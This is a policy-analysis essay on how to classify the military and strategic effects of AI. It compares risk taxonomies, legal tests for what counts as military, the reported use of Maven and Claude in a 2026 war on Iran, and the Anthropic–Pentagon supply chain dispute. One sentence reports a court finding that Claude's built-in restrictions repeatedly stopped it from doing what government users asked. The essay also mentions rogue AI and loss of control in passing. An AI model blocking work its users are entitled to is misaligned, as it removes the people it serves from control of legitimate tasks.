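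The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, so it also shows the trouble with using the three ideas as categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that structural risks overlap with the other two kinds. It adds that someone could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries.

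Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed unintended disasters caused by negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The same dispute would arise if a ministry fielded a poorly tested weapon, because calling the result an accident might be accurate but still sound like an excuse.

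Structure is more useful as a question to ask about every effect than as a category for some of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe seem to have meant it this way, since they called it a perspective and wanted analysts to add it to the existing two. They also thought it could reveal benefits. For example, AI that made it easier to verify that neither side was mobilising would reduce the pressure to act first, even if nobody's aims changed.

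### How many deaths, and at what stage?

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked which military uses of AI could lead to a global catastrophe. They defined this as an event, or a directly connected series of events, that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They chose a threshold between the two figures in an influential earlier definition, under which 10,000 deaths might be too few and 10 million were enough. They acknowledged that any threshold was open to challenge.

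They concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to pass the threshold soon, given their cost and the capacity to produce them. They thought AI in, around or against nuclear weapons was considerably more likely to do so. This comparison is useful to someone whose job is to prevent the worst outcomes, and it contrasts with public debate, which focuses on autonomous weapons. The judgement about those weapons will need revisiting as drones become cheaper and more numerous.

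But a threshold excludes everything below it. On this definition, a war that killed two million people in one country would not count, because the deaths would not be spread across several regions. Severity is also hard to attribute to AI when AI is one of several causes. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and fast decision-support systems raised its annual probability from 1% to 1.1%. The systems would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, although a history of the war might mention the systems only in passing.

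Other schemes sort risks by when they may occur in the life of an AI system. According to Puscas, two British research groups, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, did this in 2023. Their stages are design, training and testing; development and usage; and longer-term deployment and diffusion. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes a similar model by Clare, in which training can produce a system with the wrong goals, deployment allows misuse, and spread through society brings systemic risks.

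Sorting by stage helps identify who can still act. A developer can fix a model before release, a buyer can restrict how staff use it, and once everyone has it, governments may need to agree on a remedy. The fast decision-support system passes every test in its first stage and may serve its buyer well for years. The danger appears when both sides have adopted such systems, so a ministry that only tests its own purchases will not find it. Sorting by stage also suggests that risks arrive in sequence, a weakness Arda notes in Clare's version. Competitive pressure can raise the risk at every stage.

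### Where general taxonomies put military matters

General classifications of AI risk have no settled place for military risks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, whose work Arda summarises, divide catastrophic risks by source into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI, meaning systems that humans can no longer control. These categories do not separate military risks from civilian ones. An arms race fits under the AI race, but a deliberate attack by a state might count as malicious use, and an army's careless handling of a weapon as an organisational risk.

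Critch and Russell sort harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists their six types: diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference to side effects, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. This classification does give the military its own type, but only for harm that a state intends. A disaster that a defence ministry caused by mistake would fall under one of the other types, along with the mistakes of private firms.

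Arda's own taxonomy is closer to the subject of strategic effects because it covers only risks to domestic and international politics. It sorts 12 risks into four groups, one of which, geopolitical pressures, includes an AI arms race. Arda says the 12 risks are not mutually exclusive and reinforce one another. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from earlier publications, has 24 types in its domain taxonomy, and researchers who use it often assign several types to one item.

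The most official general taxonomy is the yearly assessment that governments requested after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, and only "emerging risks" at the frontier of their capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

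Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divide these into eight topics, from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market. None of the eight is military use, though they include some military matters, such as cyberattacks by groups associated with states. Because the classification covers only general-purpose AI, it oddly includes a language model that drafts plans in a headquarters but excludes a program that can only recognise tanks, even if the program leads to far more deaths.

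Classifications can also use the same term for different things. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for those that result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Two officials could therefore agree that a risk was systemic while one was thinking about how widely people use AI and the other about how much damage a model could do.

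### One effect in every scheme

The table below shows where the fast decision-support system fits in each classification. Few of the researchers discuss this exact case, so the placements apply each scheme's definitions to it.

| Scheme | What it sorts on | Place of the fast decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Type of use, domain or issue | Military; also nuclear if it informs decisions about nuclear weapons |
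| Puscas | Source or effect of the risk | Escalation; also miscalculation if its advice is wrong |
| Morgan and colleagues | Kind of concern | Strategic, under escalation |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Causal path | Structure |
| Maas and colleagues | Severity | Included only if it could contribute to a million deaths |
| The two British centres | Stage of the system's life | Longer-term deployment and diffusion |
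| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of catastrophe | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Diffusion of responsibility, or wilful indifference if leaders knew the danger |
| Arda | Type of political risk | Geopolitical pressures |
| Chin | Seven separate characteristics | Unintentional, second-order and five other labels |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Type of risk | As many of the 24 types as apply |
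| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunction or systemic risk | No clear place; the nearest topic is human autonomy, if leaders defer to the system |

Most of these classifications are compatible, because even those that look like rivals mostly answer different questions. The same effect can be military, strategic and structural at once, so an official could use several classifications together.

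The schemes disagree about which effects to include. Maas and colleagues' scheme excludes the effect if it leads only to a small war, and the effect does not fit naturally into any category in the international assessment. The schemes also differ on blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective draws attention away from individual culprits, while Critch and Russell's approach would lead an investigator to ask whether leaders had known the danger and accepted it. A foreign ministry that wanted an agreement with the rival would probably find the structural perspective more useful, while a parliamentary inquiry after a disaster would want Critch and Russell's approach.

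### Do people who use the same scheme agree?

Analysts may sort the same effect differently even when a scheme's categories look clear. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well analysts agree when they use the general, military and domain-specific categories, the UNIDIR clusters or RAND's 2020 headings.

The RAND study comes nearest to testing whether people can apply its taxonomy consistently. Two researchers independently coded the open-ended interview answers. But Morgan and colleagues report consistency using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers go together across experts, not whether the two coders agreed. The value was 0.75 for benefits and 0.13 for risks, so an expert who named one risk was not especially likely to name any other. This suggests that "risk of military AI" is a loose collection of separate worries, which is a reason for having a taxonomy,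 but it doesn't show that people could apply this one consistently.

Civilian studies of AI risks and incidents do measure agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Four recent ones used quite different designs:

| Study | What people or models sorted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Unmitigated? (2026)* | Passages in company reports, by whether they acknowledged any AI risk | Kappa of 0.43–0.72 between people and 0.64–0.88 between a language model and people |
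| *When AI Fails, What's Next? (2026)* | Responses to AI incidents, with 32 possible labels | Kappa of 0.76 between two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between a model and each of them |
| *What Breaks When LLMs Code? (2026)* | Failures of AI coding assistants, with several labels allowed | Kappa of 0.93 and 1.00 between two trained coders and the lead author |
| *The AI Model Risk Catalog (2025)* | AI incidents, which a model sorted into two existing taxonomies | Three runs for each incident, keeping labels that appeared at least twice |

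The company-report figures are the most discouraging, because some pairs of coders reached only 0.43 even though they just had to decide whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. The team later applied the 24 MIT risk types, but a person reviewed labels the model had already chosen. Reviewing a label is easier than choosing one independently, so *Unmitigated?* provides no comparable figure for agreement on which risk was present.

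An average can also hide weak categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the overall kappa between the two people who applied the labels was a respectable 0.76, but it was only 0.17 for the label on protection against conflicts of interest. The Jaccard index, which ignores labels that neither person applied, was 0.66, meaning that both people applied about two-thirds of the labels that at least one of them used. A ministry that relied on one analyst would therefore depend a good deal on that person's judgement.

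Training seems to help a lot. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, two new coders worked through 100 reported problems together, then sorted 30 and 39 more on their own. Their scores were near-perfect, which suggests that people can learn to apply a scheme as its author does. But the author's way may not be the best one, and untrained officials in another country might not apply the scheme the same way. The samples were also small, and software faults are probably easier to identify than the causes of a diplomatic crisis.

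In both studies that made the comparison, a model tended to agree with people more than the people agreed with each other. This can happen even if the model has no special insight. Suppose two people each depart from the usual classification on 10% of items, but on different items. They disagree with each other on 20% of items, while a model that always gives the usual classification disagrees with each of them on only 10%.

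*The AI Model Risk Catalog* ran a model three times, which is a check on random variation. If the model had an 80% chance of applying a label correctly on each run, and its errors were independent, a majority of three runs would be correct about 90% of the time. But if the model misunderstood the definition, it would probably make the same mistake each time, and the vote would not help. For military effects, where much of the evidence is secret and governments dispute the facts, such misunderstandings may be a larger problem than random variation.

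### Trees and tags

A tree, such as Critch and Russell's taxonomy, gives each effect one place. An analyst answers a series of questions, and each answer leads to a smaller branch. With tags, an analyst attaches as many labels to an effect as apply.

A tree avoids the double counting that comes with listing an effect under several headings, and it gives each effect one obvious owner.

The drawback of a tree is that an early mistake undermines the steps after it. Suppose two analysts answer three questions about each effect and agree on each question 90% of the time, independently. They will agree on all three in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), whether they use a tree or tags. When they disagree, analysts using tags still share most of their labels, but analysts using a tree who disagree on the first question end up on different branches and may not answer the same questions afterwards.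 Critch and Russell's tree is especially difficult to use on foreign armed forces because the analyst has to know what leaders expected and intended.

Chin makes the case for tags, describing six catastrophic risks by seven characteristics: whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI is competent or fails, whether humans or AI cause the harm, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the path to harm is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct or second-order effect. Each label comes with possible remedies, such as customer checks for intentional harm and whole-system safety engineering methods for non-linear paths. An official facing a new risk could look up the remedies for its labels without waiting for someone to add a branch to a classification tree.

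Chin labels geopolitical risk, meaning instability from the race to develop AI, as unintentional, non-linear, harmful to outsiders and second-order, and marks the other three characteristics "variable". The fast decision-support system would share those four labels, but the other three are easier to settle because the case is specific. The AI is competent, humans and AI act together, and several parties are involved. The labels are therefore more informative about a particular effect than about a broad class of risks.

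The seven characteristics give 192 possible combinations, far more than anyone needs for six risks, yet they barely separate biological from cyber risks. Chin's labels for cyber offence match those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on six of the seven characteristics, even though defences such as vaccines and software updates have little in common. Some labels are also debatable. For example, Chin treats the harm from such weapons as largely confined to those directly involved, but a pandemic would spread well beyond them.

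Tags are hard to apply consistently, even for the person who invented them. Chin marks two characteristics of gradual loss of control over AI, competence and order, as "variable" in the discussion, but labels the same risk "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. The other 40 labels match, so this is a minor slip, though it occurred within a single-author paper. Chin acknowledges that the choice of characteristics is subjective.

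Analysts can resolve part of the conflict between trees and tags by deciding what they are sorting. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes its categories as mutually exclusive, yet its coders gave many incidents more than one label. This is consistent because one incident can contain several failures, each of which can belong to a single category. Analysts can sort strategic effects the same way. For example, the spread of fast decision-support systems consists of a purchase, a quicker assessment, a rival's response and a shorter crisis. The whole sequence fits several categories, but analysts can place each step in one fairly easily.

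A government could combine the two methods by giving each effect one lead office and as many tags as it needs. The defence ministry might lead on fast decision-support systems, with tags that alert the diplomats who handle crises and the engineers who test software. The government could then count each effect once, under its lead office, and search the tags for everything relevant to a crisis.

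## What makes a use of AI military?

A government that gives each effect of AI one lead office has to know when the defence ministry should lead. It could define military effects as those that come from the use of AI by armed forces or for military purposes, but a use can meet one of these tests without meeting the other. An army that flies drones to find flood survivors meets only the first, while a private firm that picks out targets in satellite images for the same army meets only the second.

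Besides the user and the purpose, laws, diplomatic texts and contracts use other tests, which may include what a system's makers designed it for, what function it performs, and whether the setting is an armed conflict.

### Five tests

The user test is the easiest to apply, because armed forces know which units they have and roughly what software they buy. It works well for the guns that warships use to detect and destroy incoming missiles automatically. More than 40 states have deployed these since the 1980s, according to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a global commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The test works badly for payroll software, which does the same job for soldiers as for shop assistants and goes wrong in the same ways.

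The purpose test correctly classifies the firm that finds targets for an army, but it works less well for the drones that look for flood survivors. Their purpose is humanitarian, but a neighbouring state will see reconnaissance aircraft that could watch its border the next day. States react to what a rival could do as well as to what it intends, so a use with a civilian purpose can still have a strategic effect. It is also unclear what "military purposes" covers. When the AI Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the term would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and help for other countries against terrorism.

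Under the design test, a system is military if its makers built it for war. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and destroys radars, is military by this test even in storage. But the test fails for general-purpose models. Researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Llama, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Because Llama was designed for civilian use, an official applying only the design test would have missed this military use.

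The function test classifies a use of AI by the task it performs. Selecting a target is a military task whether a soldier or a contractor does it, and whether the software is custom-made or commercial. Any supermarket chain schedules fuel deliveries, so the test would class an army's fuel software as civilian, even though a lack of fuel can stop an armoured offensive as easily as a lack of shells.

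The setting test depends on whether there is an armed conflict. Lawyers need it because international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, applies mainly in armed conflicts. It also covers a militia that steers a hobby drone into a tank, which the user test excludes if "armed forces" means those of a state. Its major weakness is that it leaves out peacetime uses. A missile-warning system is most important when no war is under way, and a false alarm from it could start one.

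### How two European laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act uses the purpose test. *Article 2* excludes systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act doesn't use the user test, because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A contractor that analyses targets for an army is therefore exempt, just as the army is. The Act doesn't use the design test either, since the exclusion covers systems "with or without modification".

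Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, sets out what happens when a system's purpose changes. If the police borrow an army's system for recognising vehicles in drone footage, the Act applies even if they use it only temporarily, and they must make sure that it complies unless it already does. Conversely, the Act does not apply to an army's use of a commercial system for defence. If a company sells a system for both civilian and military use, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains outside it.

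Making the new user responsible is reasonable because they changed the system's purpose. But the police in this example may know less about the system than anyone else involved. The manufacturer may have kept the training data secret, and the army may have tested the system only on tanks.

National security is harder to separate from ordinary policing than war is from peace. The Act covers law enforcement and public security but not national security, and an analysis published by Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, stressed how hard they are to separate in practice. Using cameras to look for terrorists at a railway station could count as either policing or national security. The word "exclusively" helps a little, since a station that also used the cameras to catch pickpockets could not rely on the exclusion.

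The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that does not cover matters "relating to national defense" at all (quoted in SecurityWeek). A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to national security, but may choose to. The European Commission (2025) explained that the defence exclusion follows from the Council's founding statute, and that national security work must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

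The defence exclusion covers defence matters rather than particular systems, so it should stop applying to an army's system once the police use it to investigate burglaries. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists law enforcement and border control among the public activities that states may need to treat differently when applying the convention, which implies that the convention covers them. But a government that moved the system to its border guards could say it was protecting national security, and then it would have no duty to apply the convention. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, as saying the text was so broad and full of caveats that it raised serious questions about whether it could be enforced.

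### What two diplomatic texts mean by "military"

European lawmakers needed a definition in order to leave military AI out. Diplomats who wanted to cover it have managed without one.

The United States led the drafting of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 47 states had endorsed by November 2023, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The declaration is not legally binding. It covers "military AI capabilities" and defines AI and autonomy, but not "military". In effect it relies on the user test, because states promise that "their military organizations" will adopt its principles.

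The result is very broad. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law professor, explain in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the term includes finance, payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion as well as weapons. One reason to include administrative software is that the Declaration asks states to reduce unintended bias, and software that recommends officers for promotion can be biased. Steene and Jenks add that testing and safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, so a payroll program would not need the tests that a missile needs.

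The Declaration has no rule for a military system that passes into civilian use. If an army gave its surveillance software to the police, the promises about military organisations would no longer apply. Until then, the Declaration offers some protection. Under it, states should give each military capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it within them, so an army that found a new use for the software should test it again.

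The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), uses "domain" to mean a field of activity, not a warfighting domain such as the sea. It covers weapons and "systems that support military operations" and explicitly excludes AI in the civilian domain, but it defines neither domain. States may have found it easier to agree on a phrase that each could read in its own way.

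A military system that moved to a hospital would presumably leave the resolution's scope. A commercial model adopted by an army is a harder case. The resolution covers AI in the military domain from before design to retirement, but the company designed and trained the model in the civilian domain. Read literally, the resolution leaves out the stages at which the developer could most easily have fixed the model's faults.

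### Payroll software and police drones

The table below applies the tests to two awkward cases and, for comparison, to three others.

| Use of AI | User | Purpose | Design | Function | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry runs ordinary payroll software | Military | Arguable | Civilian | Civilian | Either |
| Police fly an armed drone against a gunman | Civilian in most countries | Civilian | Depends on the drone | Military | Civilian |
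| An army's reconnaissance drone looks for flood survivors | Military | Civilian | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| A militia steers a hobby drone into a tank | Not a state's armed forces | Military | Civilian | Military | Military |
| An air force selects targets with purpose-built software in a war | Military | Military | Military | Military | Military |

The legal texts classify payroll software and armed police drones in nearly opposite ways. Military payroll software is a military capability under the Declaration. The AI Act excludes it if paying soldiers counts as a defence purpose, but a company that also sells the same program to shops must comply anyway. An armed police drone is outside the Declaration because the police are not a military organisation. In the EU, the AI Act covers the drone unless the government can show that the flight served only national security.

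The user test also makes the result depend on how a country organises its police. France's gendarmes belong to the armed forces, so the same flight could count as military in a French village and civilian in a British one.

These tests don't determine whether a use matters strategically. The payroll program will hardly ever change what a state can achieve against its rivals. Police drones could do so indirectly if they helped a government stay in power. A foreign ministry might therefore want to track their spread, even though they count as civilian under most of the tests.

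### The Global Commission's matrix

The Global Commission (GC REAIM) treated uses of AI as military to varying degrees. It listed 12 areas of activity in which armed forces use AI, only one of which covers weapons and the vehicles, ships and aircraft that carry them. Seven are "non-operational", meaning administrative work that builds a force's capabilities, and five are "operational", meaning direct support for missions.

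The examples include uses far from the battlefield. The British defence ministry uses AI to check applicants' medical records, and France uses software robots to help manage equipment in its warehouses. Other examples are an algorithm that controls the resuscitation of wounded patients and an Australian experiment in which soldiers steered ground robots with brain signals. The commission excluded strategic decisions, such as choosing alliances or starting a war, from the matrix. It knew of no AI system that leaders regularly used for such decisions in 2025.

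The commissioners then rated each area on four criteria: how much the use differs from civilian AI, how much it involves systems whose failure could kill people or cause other serious damage, how much it relies on machine learning (software that learns from data), and how easily a fault could spread to other activities.

| Area | Differs from civilian AI | Safety-critical | Machine learning | Spread of faults |
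|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Human and legal resources | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Research and testing | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Procurement | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
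| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence and reconnaissance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Platforms and weapons | High | High | High | High |
| Human augmentation | Moderate to high | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Cyber and information | High | High | High | High |

The commission gave the highest priority to four areas: command, intelligence, weapons, and cyber and information. It also wanted attention given to research, procurement and training, because mistakes there affect everything that follows.

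For a government deciding where to start, this ranking is more useful than a yes-or-no test. Payroll, which is closest to human resources, stays on the list but near the bottom. The matrix also corrects the function test's mistake about fuel, since logistics counts as military and gets a moderate rating for its effects on other activities.

There is some reason to doubt the first criterion, however. The commission gave military medicine a lower priority because it resembles civilian medicine, despite the high risk to life. That makes sense if civilian regulators already supervise the same products, but less sense in the EU, where the AI Act doesn't cover a medical AI system that an army uses for defence purposes. The ratings are also the commissioners' collective judgement, and some are debatable. The commission rated cyber highly distinctive, yet one of its examples is software that looks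 for anomalies in network traffic, a kind of software that banks also use.

### Maven in the war on Iran

American forces' use of the Maven Smart System for targeting is clearly military. Palantir, an American data company, supplies the software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

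Maven is military by all five tests, but one of its parts is harder to classify. The Intercept (2026) relayed Wall Street Journal reports that American forces had used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in the strikes on Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It linked this use to Maven. Claude is a general-purpose model, so its design is civilian. But Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and these reports do not make clear which version the forces used. The design test does not clearly classify a model that a company has adapted for military customers.

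#### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Klare gives more than 170. The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Klare cites a New York Times report, based on US officials, that investigators had reached this conclusion. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States and found grounds to believe it was a war crime.

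AI's part in the strike is still in dispute. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. It also quotes David Petraeus, a retired American general, who believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, because a person may have approved a bad recommendation from Maven. With so many targets to approve in a day, that person may have had little time to question it.

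Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, since AI was one of several factors and the Pentagon had published nothing. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

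In March, the Pentagon opened an inquiry whose findings could settle much of this, but it had released none by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

The use was military whatever the inquiry concludes, but calling it military doesn't help to explain what went wrong. Old images could have misled analysts who worked entirely by hand, and the remedy for that would be better intelligence. If officers trusted Maven too readily, they need more time and training. Calling the use military also doesn't show that the system served its government's goals. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thought leaders had confused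 the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### When a supplier draws the line

The day before the war began, the US government tried to cut all ties with Anthropic over a contract. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

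In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without those restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

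The two restrictions do not separate military uses from civilian ones, since Anthropic had accepted a good deal of military work. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a function test. The ban on mass surveillance depends on whom the system watches, which none of the five tests considers. Even the function test can be disputed. If an officer approves each of Maven's targets in a few seconds, a human is still in the process, but a critic could say that the software is choosing the targets. An appeals court later noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation that was already under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

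Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, and it believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Both arguments have force. A developer probably knows more than a general about its model's weaknesses, but it isn't accountable to voters.

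The courts have disagreed too. In August the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. The district court considered a procurement law for the armed forces, while the Washington case arose under a separate law on supply chains, identified in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

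The two courts also described the technology differently. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The district court noted that the usage terms for military work were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an incident involving a health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

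If the district court is right about this, a contract is a weak way to control military AI. The supplier has to trust its customer to keep the terms, and the customer can switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Legislation would bind every supplier. If Congress prohibited either of the two uses, the words "all lawful uses" would exclude it too.

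## How does civilian AI come to have military and strategic effects?

The Pentagon could threaten to drop Anthropic because other civilian companies sell similar models. Civilian AI means AI that people develop or deploy outside the armed forces, whoever later uses it. The civilian field is much larger than the military one. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, puts infrastructure spending by the largest American cloud companies at more than $300 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for all research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion, according to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*.

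Much military AI starts as a civilian product. Civilian AI can also change relations between states without any army using it, for example by making one country much richer than its neighbours.

### The SIPRI report

In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) set out to map the ways civilian AI can endanger peace. They thought nobody had done this systematically, because earlier work tended to focus on a single scenario, technology or rivalry. Their report came from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN's disarmament office, with EU funding. More than 200 experts contributed between 2022 and 2025, at events ranging from closed meetings with companies to workshops for graduate students.

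The report describes risks along four dimensions:

- the causal pathway, which is misuse, accident or structure;
- the characteristics of the AI, such as whether it is a general-purpose model or a specialised one;
- the domain of impact, which is political, cyber or physical;
- the state of knowledge, meaning whether the risk is known or speculative.

Each risk is tagged on all four of these dimensions rather than assigned to one branch of a tree. The researchers examine only the causal pathway in detail.

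#### Misuse

Their political example is the Slovak parliamentary election of 2023. In the last days of the campaign, during a silent period when parties are meant to stay out of the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online. The pro-European candidate seemed to be discussing how to rig the vote. He quickly denied it was real, but it went viral and he lost to a Russia-friendly opponent. People still dispute whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped to make it. Although the case is good evidence that such misuse is easy, it only weakly supports the claim that it changes governments.

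In the cyber example, a group of criminals used Claude for theft and extortion. The physical example is the commercial drone. DJI, the market leader, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons, yet armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and elsewhere. SIPRI's report acknowledges that this problem is old, since ISIS once favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. It argues that AI is different because it reduces the skill an attacker needs, lets a few people operate on a large scale, and may make new kinds of harm possible.

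#### Accident and structure

Accidents include technical failures, and most failures of civilian AI have no effect on peace. But the researchers worry that chatbot errors could accumulate online until people no longer know what to believe. If a cyberattack then paralysed part of a country, its government might struggle to calm a public that had already decided which foreign state to blame. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet seen the whole sequence happen.

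Boulanin and colleagues also count harm from technology that works as intended, such as the global warming that followed from the success of the combustion engine. This blurs their categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call global warming structural, because no single careful engineer or driver could have prevented it.

The report discusses four scenarios under "structure". AI could redistribute power within and between states. People could depend on AI so heavily that they lose the ability to judge its advice. The industry's demand for minerals, water, energy and cheap labour could cause unrest in poorer countries. Finally, companies could release their best models openly, which would help armies and criminals catch up. If companies kept them closed instead, that could push states that feel inferior towards other disruptive weapons.

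#### What the experts thought

To compare the three domains of misuse, the researchers invited internationally recognised experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to a series of dialogues. The experts rated their concern about each domain from 0 to 5 (most concerned). Only 14 or 15 people answered each question, and nobody chose 0 or 1.

| Use of AI | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
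|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4.9 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.4 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |

Experts also assessed whether generative AI had created new threats or only expanded or altered old ones. Nine of 14 saw new threats in the digital domain and eight of 15 in the political domain, but only three of 11 saw them in the physical domain.

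The ratings measure how worried these people were, not how likely or harmful the misuse is. They also cover only misuse, although in discussion experts disagreed much more about accidents and structural harm. The political score is somewhat at odds with the report's observation that AI seems to have had no dramatic effect on the many elections of 2024. The researchers attribute this partly to precautions by companies and governments, an explanation that may be right but is hard to test.

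Experts tended to worry most about the subjects they knew best. AI specialists stressed what AI newly makes possible, while specialists in fields such as biosecurity compared AI with earlier technologies and saw less change.

Boulanin and colleagues propose "responsible innovation", in which developers look for possible harms and reduce them before release. They say this could prevent or mitigate most, if not all, of the risks. But DJI's experience suggests that a company can oppose military use and still be unable to stop it. They do accept that self-regulation will not be enough, and they call for governments to set minimum standards.

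### Armed forces adopt a civilian model

SIPRI's categories help to explain how civilian AI does harm. Civilian AI can also alter the power of states, most simply when a state buys it. A company trains a model for ordinary customers, a defence ministry buys access, security staff approve it, and soldiers and officials start to use it. The state's position changes only if they then do something better or faster that matters to a rival.

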